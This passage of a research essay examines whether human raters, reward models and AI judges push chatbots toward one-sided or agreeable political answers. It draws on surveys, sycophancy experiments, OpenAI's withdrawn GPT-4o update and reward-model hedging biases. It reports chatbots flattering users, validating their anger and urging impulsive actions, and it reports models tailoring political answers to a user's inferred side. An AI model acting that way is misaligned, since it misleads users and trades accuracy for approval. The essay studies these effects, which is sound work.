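| Stays impartial even when the user disagrees | 19% | 16% | 40% |
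| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Agrees with the participant | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |

Someone who likes a balanced answer and has to explain why will probably mention the balance, so the 66% is weak evidence that balance is why they liked it. The praise for tone is more interesting because it was common for all three kinds of answer. People may largely be approving of a calm manner, which a decisive answer can also have.

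Balanced answers did worse on clarity, possibly because they had to fit two arguments into 150 words. People who liked them praised their clarity less often, and 20% of the comments on disliked balanced answers complained of confusing writing, compared with 6% for one-sided answers. Complaints that the answer didn't address the question were also slightly more common for disliked balanced answers (18%) than for disliked default answers (15%). But few people disliked the balanced answers, so the 18% amounts to fewer than 30 complaints among more than 3,700 ratings. If many participants had been impatient for a verdict, there should have been more of these complaints.

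Some participants did value a stated position. One praised Grok's default answer on gun control because it "immediately stated" its position without sugar-coating, and about a quarter of the comments on one-sided answers that participants liked mentioned a reasoned stance. PARETO has no condition designed to test this preference properly. Its one-sided answers were advocacy written from one camp's perspective. Raters might like a fair account of both cases, followed by a judgment about which is stronger, better than either advocacy or a balanced answer without a conclusion.

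Participants also gave lower scores to answers to loaded prompts than to answers to neutral ones, especially when the answers were defaults. An answer to "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" has to accept the premise or question it, and either choice will annoy someone. But part of the drop may be a reaction to the question itself, which came from a stranger and which some participants probably resented.

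### Asking models to be neutral

In a 2025 survey, Hall and fellow political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans which party an answer seemed to favour. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They saw answers from different models side by side, which is closer to how developers collect preferences than PARETO's method of showing one answer at a time.

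*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. Republicans saw this lean in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the country should abolish it because human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning.

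The study's most direct evidence on raters' preferences comes from an experiment in which the researchers instructed models to be neutral. When given this instruction, a Google model answering a question on the death penalty acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments from both sides, and concluded that there was no consensus. Neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". According to Harrison, people found them less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model that wrote them. Polarization Research Lab also reports higher satisfaction, and a fall in perceived slant that was largest among Republicans. Interest in future use rose modestly, and the researchers attribute the increase to Republicans.

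Raters don't always punish ambivalence. The neutral instruction made answers both more even-handed and more hesitant, and people still rated them more highly. Raters' usual dislike of admitted uncertainty also almost disappeared in the PRISM conversations on controversial topics. But because balance and hedging changed together in the neutral-instruction experiment, it can't show whether people liked the hesitant wording or tolerated it for the sake of the balance.

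It is also weaker evidence of a preference for balance than it first appears. If the original answers leaned left, an instruction to be neutral moves them towards Republicans, and Republicans who only wanted answers closer to their own opinions would rate the neutral ones higher. Democrats' ratings are a better test, because neutrality removes a lean in their favour. A higher rating on average, or among Republicans, doesn't show that Democrats preferred the neutral answers. PARETO suggests they might not have, since liberals in that study slightly preferred GPT's default answer to its balanced one.

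Hall reports that in a later round of the survey, covering models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than the other groups did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers, but all three groups rated the unslanted answers much higher. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers rather than flattering ones. If this comparison can be taken at face value, it supports the strong version of the case, in which people prefer balance even to answers that favor their own side.

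This comparison calls for caution because the researchers did not assign the slant, so slanted and unslanted answers may have differed in other ways. A better model, for example, may write answers that are both clearer and less slanted. The same people also judged slant and quality. Someone who dislikes an answer may look for a reason and settle on slant, while an answer that subtly agrees with her may seem simply correct. PARETO is better evidence on this point because it avoids both problems. Its researchers decided which side each answer argued, and participants gave their positions before reading it. Participants liked their own side's answer best, by a small margin.

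### From approval to choice

Both surveys are American, and the United States is unusual in having two parties that take opposing sides on most issues. In a country with five parties, a balanced answer would need more than two paragraphs or would leave some voters out. PARETO's sample was also fairly young and had more women than men. This is a smaller worry because Stray and colleagues found that demographic traits made little difference to approval once they had accounted for the issue, the prompt and the participant's side.

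The survey's short answers are a bigger limitation. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of a *Washington Post* test of political slant. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 38% of the time with the newspaper's word limit and 16.7% of the time without it. If a tight limit makes models more likely to give only one side's arguments, PARETO's 150-word default answers may have been more slanted than the answers people ordinarily get. Balanced answers would then have a smaller advantage over defaults in practice than in the survey.

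PARETO also tested only one format for balanced answers. Each participant saw four answers drawn at random from eight kinds, an average of 0.5 balanced answers per person, so hardly anyone had time to tire of the format. Someone who uses an assistant every day would repeatedly see the same opening, matched paragraphs and closing remark on trade-offs. Even with so little exposure, 18% of the comments on disliked balanced answers called them generic or canned.

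The survey also encouraged participants to focus on fairness. It told them to imagine that an AI had given the reply to someone's question, then asked whether the reply was fair, whether it was biased against their view and whether it included their view. Anyone answering those questions is likely to focus on whether the reply is impartial. A user with her own question and a decision to make may care more about getting help with it. Approval in PARETO correlated strongly with participants' willingness to use the AI again, but that was also only a prediction of their own behaviour.

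The history of news gives reason to doubt that people who say they approve of balance will choose it. Hall cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party. In the twentieth century newspapers began to compete on neutral reporting, and for almost 40 years federal rules required broadcasters to present contrasting views. Partisan outlets then returned with talk radio, cable television and the internet. Technology and regulation drove much of this, so audiences' tastes may have changed less than the news did. But many people have chosen partisan news when it was available, and PARETO's participants never saw a balanced answer alongside one that took their side.

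## The case that raters reward agreement with their own side

Most raters who seem to prefer decisive answers may instead prefer answers that agree with them, just as people who buy a partisan newspaper usually buy one that shares their politics. For example, a rater who wants her city to move police money to social services may find "Yes, move it" clear and sensible and "No, keep it" biased, although the two answers are equally direct.

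Raters can reward agreement with their own side without being vain. A contested question has no answer key, so they judge answers by their own opinions. If a rater is convinced that abortion is wrong, an answer arguing that it is wrong looks correct to her and a firm answer on the other side looks mistaken, so clarity helps an answer only when she agrees with it.

The survey by Stray and colleagues, which compared eight kinds of answer on 20 issues, fits this account. On 17 issues, conservatives most approved of the answer that argued the conservative side. Liberals most approved of the liberal answer on 14. The balanced answer ranked first on only one issue for each group.

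The own-side premium is how much more a rater approves of an answer that argues for her own position than of a balanced one. In PARETO it averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, for conservatives and liberals alike. Participants rated answers that argued for the opposite position 0.21 lower than balanced ones, a difference more than three times as large as the premium.

### How large a majority a decisive answer needs

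Whether the premium pushes an assistant towards decisive answers depends on how many raters share the answer's side, and on how the developer combines their judgements. Averaged over the two camps, a one-sided answer in PARETO scored 0.745 from its own side and 0.475 from the other, while a balanced answer scored 0.685 from both. If a share q of the raters is on the decisive answer's side, its average approval is

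0.745q + 0.475(1 − q)

This exceeds 0.685 when q is greater than (0.685 − 0.475) / (0.745 − 0.475), or 0.21/0.27, which is about 78%. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, which alone could move the result by three or four percentage points either way.

Pairwise comparisons can give a different result because a supporter who slightly prefers the decisive answer casts one vote, and so does an opponent who finds it much worse than the balanced one. If each rater votes for the answer she approves of more, the decisive answer wins when a bare majority of raters support its position.

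| Raters on the decisive answer's side | Average approval, decisive | Average approval, balanced | Votes for the decisive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.685 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.637 | 0.685 | 60% |
| 70% | 0.664 | 0.685 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.691 | 0.685 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.745 | 0.685 | 100% |

The last column is only illustrative, because PARETO's participants never voted between two answers. Real votes would also be less orderly, since a premium of 0.06 may mean that many people on the answer's side barely notice a difference. Suppose 65% of them picked the decisive answer, along with 10% of their opponents. The decisive answer would then need about 73% of the panel on its side to win. The true threshold probably lies somewhere between 50% and 78%, and it falls as small preferences decide votes more reliably.

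The premium also varies by issue. Among opponents of abortion it was 0.26 or about 0.19, depending on how one reads the published percentage. If supporters of legal abortion rated an anti-abortion answer the average 0.21 below a balanced one, the anti-abortion answer would win on average approval once about 45% to 52% of the panel agreed with it. The gap may well be larger than average on such a divisive issue, which would raise the share needed. Still, even an evenly divided panel may give a balanced answer on abortion little or no advantage.

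### Mixed and lopsided panels

When a panel divides evenly on an issue, neither average ratings nor votes push the assistant towards taking sides. Average ratings favour the balanced answer by 0.075. Votes produce a tie, so a reward model trained on them would learn no difference between the two answers, and training would leave the assistant's habits roughly unchanged.

With a 60:40 panel, average ratings still favour balance, but the decisive answer now wins 60% of the votes. With a weak penalty on drift (β = 0.1), that is enough to raise an assistant's share of decisive answers from 50% to 98%, and all the additional ones would take the majority's side. Someone who only counted how often the assistant took a side would conclude that raters strongly prefer decisiveness, even though 40% of them would have preferred balance every time.

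The majority of a panel could favour the liberal position on taxing the wealthy and the conservative one on school vouchers, and the assistant would learn to side decisively with each. Stray and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' default answers, which mostly leaned liberal but pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. The models' training text and the instructions developers give raters could also produce this pattern, so finding it isn't evidence that lopsided panels were the cause.

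The best evidence on who rates answers comes from academic surveys, which often recruit through Prolific. Stray and colleagues recruited more liberals than conservatives in their pilot studies, so they set quotas for the main survey. At $2.25 per person, the liberal and moderate places filled within a few days. They then reopened the survey to conservatives alone and raised the payment to $3.00.

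The skew also appears outside the United States. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) recruited 331 Germans through Prolific to try a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. They controlled recruitment by education and sex, but the participants still leaned left, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and supported left-leaning parties more than the German public does. If their positions followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 2.1, about three times as many participants were left of the midpoint as right of it.

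That ratio is close to the 78% threshold and far above a bare majority. But a panel's general leaning overstates its agreement on any one issue, because many people hold both liberal and conservative views. Quotas don't guarantee an even split on each issue either, since a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives can still divide 70:30 on labour unions. To know which way a panel will push an assistant, a developer would have to ask raters for their position on each issue, as PARETO did.

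AI companies' paid annotators differ from Prolific volunteers. They work from detailed guidelines and may live in other countries, where American party lines mean little. Most default answers in PARETO lean liberal, as votes from a left-leaning pool would produce, but the companies' raters could lean left less than Prolific's, or lean in another direction.

### Experiments with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

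If raters reward agreement, they should rate an answer that agrees with them higher than an equally clear one that disagrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on advice about personal conflicts, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The first two experiments used four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each, the forum's readers had ruled against the person asking, while GPT-4o had endorsed what the person did. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either an endorsing reply or a disapproving one. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or didn't. All participants rated the quality of the advice on a seven-point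 scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra quality points for endorsement | The same on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the endorsing reply about 9 to 15% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the endorsing adviser more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to it. Warm tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, so it doesn't seem to explain the result. Clarity doesn't seem to explain it either, because both kinds of reply took a definite position. The disapproving reply got lower ratings even though it agreed with the forum's consensus.

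People who read an endorsing reply also rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than people who read a disapproving one, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. Endorsing replies rarely mentioned how the other person in the conflict might see it, yet participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

These gaps are smaller than the 0.27 gap between supporters' and opponents' approval of one-sided answers in PARETO. Perhaps people can recognise good advice that they don't like, and can say so more easily when asked about quality than when asked about approval. But telling someone she treated her sister badly criticises her personally, unlike an argument against carbon taxes. The experiments show that raters prefer agreement to disagreement when both are clear, but the size of that preference may be different in politics.

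Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did study politics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design of their three experiments, for which they recruited similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

- In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. For some it had instructions to validate their view on gun control, for others to question it. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.
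- The second used GPT-5 and had 1,019 participants, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.
- The third, with 1,183 participants and three different models, separated two things that an agreeable chatbot does. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed.

People consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both were instructed to take a particular line with them. This adds to the doubt about the survey round that Andrew Hall describes. People in that round gave their best ratings to answers judged unslanted, but some of that apparent preference for neutrality may be a preference for agreement.

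In the third experiment, validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and more certain. This suggests that people enjoy the validation in agreement, so a balanced answer might close part of the ratings gap with answers that take the user's side by first showing an understanding of the user's reasons. Comments in PARETO also hint at this. Among participants who liked a one-sided answer, 32% said it had put their own view well, compared with 16% of those who liked a balanced answer, which had only half as much room to do so.

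People's preference for agreement seems more robust than the effect of agreement on their opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary AI model agreed with participants more often than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticised, in all 30 decision tasks. But conversations with it made people's decisions less polarised, so agreeing with someone's first inclination evidently doesn't always push them further in that direction.

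Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with balance. The difference in ratings between an agreeable chatbot and a disagreeable one combines a reward for agreement with a penalty for disagreement. Only the reward favors taking the user's side over giving a balanced answer, because the penalty discourages contradicting the user, which balanced answers mostly avoid already. In PARETO, the penalty accounts for 0.21 of the total difference of 0.27. It also accounts for most of the difference in trust ratings in Song and colleagues' student experiment.

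A neutral condition is difficult to add because people often read supposedly neutral replies as endorsement, as Cheng and colleagues found, though their own experiments included no neutral replies. When people ask about their own conduct, an adviser who doesn't object has more or less given permission. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports studies of how talking to a chatbot affects people's satisfaction with human company, and it includes a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Its researchers chose that comparison because affirmation and challenge may each have effects. Using political topics in such a design, and adding an approval question, would measure how much more people approve of a chatbot that takes their side in conversation.

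### When the person who asks is also the rater

PARETO's participants judged replies to a stranger's question, whereas the person who clicks the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT usually asked the question herself. She is then the only rater, so q, the share of raters who hold her view, is 100% even if the country is evenly divided. Average ratings and votes both favour the answer that agrees with her, though the margin in average ratings is only 0.06.

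Training on such clicks would teach an assistant to agree with whoever is asking, as long as something reveals that person's opinion, rather than to support one side of an issue. "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" reveals the asker's opinion, but "Should abortion be legal?" doesn't, and the people who rate answers to it are again a mixed panel. One would therefore expect this kind of feedback to produce decisive answers to loaded questions and balanced answers to neutral ones.

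A commercial example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

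Before the release, a few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. It began restoring the previous version three days later, and now says the decision to launch was wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

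This is good evidence that a developer can make an assistant more agreeable by following what users seem to like. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up clicks, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of each. The behaviour OpenAI describes is also mostly emotional validation. An assistant that tells an angry user he is right to be angry won't necessarily tell a conservative he is right about guns, although the same reward could encourage both.

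An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can also adapt to one user without further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then compared models' answers with and without this history. For advice on personal conflicts, a language model judged whether each answer told the user they had done anything wrong. When the models had a memory profile summarising the user, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

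The students rated, on a four-point scale, how well each explanation of a political topic reflected their views. The history raised these ratings only when the model could infer the student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 did so somewhat accurately for 45% of the students and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%. In those cases, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than when the model inferred the student's politics wrongly or couldn't infer them.

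Jain and colleagues measured how models behave, so their study can't establish that users preferred the tailored answers. It does show that a model can identify a user's side from ordinary use and shift its political explanations towards that side, which an assistant would need to do to get higher ratings for agreeing with the user's side. But some of the increase in agreement was unrelated to the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that involved no participant. The result for GPT 5.1 also suggests that a model can have access to a user's history without becoming more agreeable.

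### Cases that agreement does not explain

Raters seem to give balanced answers some credit for being balanced. If they scored an answer by how much of it they agreed with, a balanced answer, which gives half its argument to each side, should score midway between the two one-sided ones. In PARETO that midpoint is 0.61, but the balanced answers scored 0.685. The difference is as large as the own-side premium. Some of the difference may come from the balanced answers' calm tone, or from participants who read the closing remark on trade-offs as support for their own view.

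Raters with no firm opinion also complicate the case, because they have no side for an answer to agree with. They might want the arguments set out so they can make up their minds, or they might want someone to decide for them. If they preferred decisive answers whichever side these took, that would show a taste for decisiveness itself. PARETO can't test this because each participant had to choose one of two positions, so its averages count someone who had barely thought about carbon taxes as a supporter or an opponent. Such people presumably have little own-side premium, which would mean that the premium among committed partisans is larger than 0.06.

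A survey could test this by letting participants answer "don't know" and asking the rest how strongly they hold their view. If agreement explains the premium, the premium should grow steadily with conviction and disappear among the undecided. The large premium among opponents of abortion fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single issue on which people tend to have strong convictions.

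Agreement also doesn't explain why raters mark down hedging on nonpolitical prompts. On Chatbot Arena, where most prompts are nonpolitical, voters mildly disliked admitted uncertainty, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias among annotators. A rater who asks how to fix a spreadsheet formula has no political side for the answer to agree with. She may have a guess and like a confident reply that matches it, but most people ask such questions because they don't know the answer.

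So raters seem to have at least two separate preferences, one for agreement on contested questions and one for plain statements on almost every kind of question. Developers typically train a reward model on all kinds of prompts together. The model could therefore learn to penalise hedging from spreadsheet questions and apply the same penalty to questions about abortion, even though raters barely penalised admitted uncertainty in conversations on controversial topics.

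## The case that the pressure comes from reward models and automated judges

During training, a reward model or an automated judge scores most of an assistant's answers, so training can push the assistant in ways that human raters did not. Suppose six in ten raters prefer decisive answers to balanced ones, and raters mark hedged answers down only slightly. If the reward model scores decisive answers much higher and consistently penalizes hedging, the assistant will learn to take sides and sound sure, even though few of the raters cared much about either.

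This would explain how preferences as weak as annotators' mild dislike of hedging or the small own-side premium in PARETO could produce strong habits. If the account is right, reward models should favour the decisive or confident answer by a wider margin than people do when both judge the same pair.

### What a six-to-four split teaches a reward model

Suppose ten raters compare a decisive and a balanced answer about the police budget, and six prefer the decisive one. Developers who have several votes on a pair have commonly kept only the majority's choice, as Zhang and colleagues note. The reward model then sees a single label, "decisive answer wins", and no trace of the four votes against. It learns by reducing an error, which for this pair is

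−ln σ(d)

where d is the decisive answer's lead in score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The error keeps shrinking as d grows, so this pair always pushes the lead upwards. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the error is

−6 ln σ(d) − 4 ln(1 − σ(d))

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d is about 0.41. Beyond that point, a larger lead costs more on the four dissenting votes than it gains on the six.

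The table shows how each method would affect an assistant that starts out giving decisive and balanced answers equally often. The model trained on majority labels is assumed to stop at 99%, since real training never reaches certainty.

| | Majority label only | All ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the decisive answer | 1 of 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Preference the reward model learns | 99% | 60% |
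| Score gap | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| Decisive share after training, β = 1 | 99% | 60% |
| Decisive share after training, β = 0.1 | almost 100% | 98% |

With a weak penalty on drift (β = 0.1), the two methods give nearly the same results, so keeping every vote protects balanced answers only if the developer also keeps drift small.

The first column also exaggerates what happens with real panels, because it describes ten people who split the same way on every prompt. If 60% of all raters would prefer the decisive answer and the developer asks three of them at random, the majority favours it about 65% of the time, or 68% with five raters. Over many prompts, the model would learn a lead of 0.6 to 0.8, well above 0.41 but far below 4.6.

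Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models handle real disagreement, using individual annotators' votes from MultiPref and a second preference dataset, HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. They called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was stronger than slight. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They trained reward models on majority labels and on all votes, and measured how strongly each model favoured whichever answer it scored higher.

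| Annotators | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

On MultiPref's divided pairs, training on all votes halved the score gap, from about 1.4 to 0.7. But the models' predictions were still about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. A prediction of 66% is close to right for a six-to-four split but much too low for a unanimous pair. The models apparently learned how often annotators disagree in general, but not which answers they disagree on.

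This is good evidence that reward models obscure disagreement, but the mechanism doesn't inherently favor decisive or balanced answers. If six in ten raters prefer the balanced answer, majority labels also exaggerate the preference for balance. The pairs that divided raters also came mostly from ordinary requests. In a sample the researchers read, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and many others came from formatting or from prompts with more than one reasonable reading.

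Dropping the divided pairs doesn't help much either. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it has to score contested answers using what it learned from uncontested ones. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict the mean and variance of opinion on each answer. These models picked the annotators' preferred answer as often as standard models did. Given one pair that divided annotators and one they agreed on, they identified the divided pair 58 to 62% of the time, while standard models did slightly worse than guessing. That improvement is hardly enough to rely on for contested questions such as abortion.

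### Penalties for a hedge

Zhou and colleagues found early evidence that reward models penalize hedging more than people do. They used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build a chat assistant, to score the openings of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a preference for the plain one more than 99% of the time. The annotators' choices used to train the model correspond to a gap of at most 0.2 between plain and hedged answers.

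Much of this seemingly enormous amplification may come from the test. The replies contained only openings such as "I think it's", which are rare in reward models' training data. The annotators compared full answers that differed in many ways besides hedging, which dilutes the effect of any one trait. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading such a comparison can be. In a sample of human choices used to train reward models, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it. The resulting models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs rewritten to differ only in structure. But people who judged those rewritten pairs favoured lists about as often as the models did.

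*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes later work that found a bias towards high-certainty responses in both a reward model and a language model trained with direct preference optimisation. That method trains an assistant directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the bias might persist even if a developer stopped using reward models.

The most thorough test of the penalty is by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They examined five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, RewardBench2, and the same OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They took questions with known answers from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and wrote each answer either flatly ("The answer is...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").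 If r is the reward, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the added uncertainty, a good reward model should follow this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

An unhedged correct answer ranks highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. The hedged wrong answer ranks above the unhedged one because it at least warns the reader.

The models broke this order by usually scoring an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, and often above a hedged correct answer too. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer outscored the wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. The table shows results before and after a correction they devised. Its two middle columns are simple averages of the published figures for the four sets of questions.

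| Reward model | Hedged mistake beats flat mistake | Hedged correct answer beats flat mistake | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

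Before the correction, the benchmark leader (first row) scored an unhedged mistake above a hedged correct answer more than half the time. The 2023 model (last row) had little accuracy to lose because it was close to guessing on these questions. It scored the hedged version of a mistake higher about a third of the time, so it penalises hedging in complete answers much less than its scores for bare openings suggested. The newer models are better at recognising correct answers, but most of them penalise hedges more.

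The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. When the benchmark leader had ranked the correct answer first, it scored the unhedged version of that answer above the hedged version in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the set of questions. When it had ranked a wrong answer first, it still scored the unhedged version of the correct answer higher in 87 to 100% of cases.

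Some of this penalty on hedging is reasonable, because hedged answers from language models are wrong more often than emphatic ones. When a reward model can't identify the right answer, a hedge is some evidence of error. But scoring a hedged correct answer below an emphatic wrong one isn't justified when the model can otherwise tell them apart, and the lost accuracy shows that it sometimes can.

The main gap in the evidence for the larger claim about reward models is that Fein and colleagues did not have people judge the same pairs. People might also severely penalise "I'm not entirely sure" before a one-line answer, in which case the models are reproducing raters' preferences. The questions also had settled answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model would penalise "The evidence on crime is mixed" as heavily, even though that may be the most accurate thing an assistant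 can say about police budgets.

To correct the penalty on hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over unhedged ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations that lay along that direction before the model computed its score. Accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1% on average, so the models could identify good answers without penalising hedging.

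The same technique failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Attempts to remove this bias also removed agreement with users who were right. A developer may therefore find the aversion to hedging fairly easy to fix, while the reward for agreeing with the user, which human raters also give, is much harder to separate from the reward for good answers.

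Length is a less obvious source of pressure. When Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct solutions to mathematics problems at an average of 477 words instead of 171, the four newer reward models chose them over incorrect solutions less often. The Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. The researchers attributed the drop to training data curated to remove an older preference for long answers. A balanced answer often needs more words than a decisive one because it presents two cases, so such a model could reject it for its length alone, even though Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer the longer answer.

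### Judges that pick a winner

Developers sometimes train assistants on preferences produced by automated judges, and they often use such judges to compare finished assistants. Zhang and colleagues tested one judge, using a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena's developers, on pairs of responses where human annotators had either agreed or disagreed about which was better. The judge could call a tie, but on the MultiPref dataset it named a winner in 74% of the pairs that had divided annotators and 73% of those they had agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57% of the divided pairs and 65% of the agreed ones.

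Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied the same tendency on contested questions. They collected about 900 questions without an agreed answer, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to matters of taste, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model worked in several roles:

- As an answerer, it reasoned about the question and then agreed, disagreed or called the matter debatable.
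- As a judge, it read two short answers, one arguing each side, and either compared them directly or scored each from 0 to 10. A tie or equal scores counted as neutral.
- In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three rounds and a third copy named a winner or a tie.

The models were mostly neutral as answerers and much less neutral in the other roles. On controversial questions, the share of neutral results fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when a model compared two answers. It fell by 46 to 68 points when the model scored them separately, and by 35 to 75 points in debates. The results were less uniform elsewhere. On moral dilemmas, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more neutral as a scorer than as an answerer.

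A model that writes "this is debatable" when asked about a policy may therefore still reward one side when grading another model's answers. In examples from Radharapu and colleagues, the judges favoured vegetarianism on grounds of health and the environment, and relied on constitutional precedent on birthright citizenship. In debates, the rate of ties depended heavily on the judging model and very little on the models arguing.

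But the judges in this experiment never saw a balanced answer. They chose between two one-sided essays, and the researchers found from reading transcripts that judges attended mainly to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. A judge can pick the better essay and still think the question is open. The answerers were also neutral partly because the prompt offered "debatable" as an option. In a trial without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The result shows that such judges could teach an assistant which side to take if all its drafts take one, but it doesn't show whether they would choose a one-sided draft over a balanced one.

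Zhang and colleagues report a small piece of evidence against this. They had a judge score answers to ambiguous requests. Those that covered several possible readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, and those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.9. Covering several readings of an unclear request isn't the same as presenting several views on abortion, but this judge evidently didn't require an answer to commit to one reading. It was biased against responses that didn't attempt an answer. Similarly, when human annotators had disagreed about whether it was better to comply with a potentially harmful request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

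### Confident but vague

Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to testing the prediction that models exaggerate people's preferences, because they had people and models judge the same pairs of answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewritten versions, which reduces the risk that a judge is responding to signs of rewriting in only one of them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

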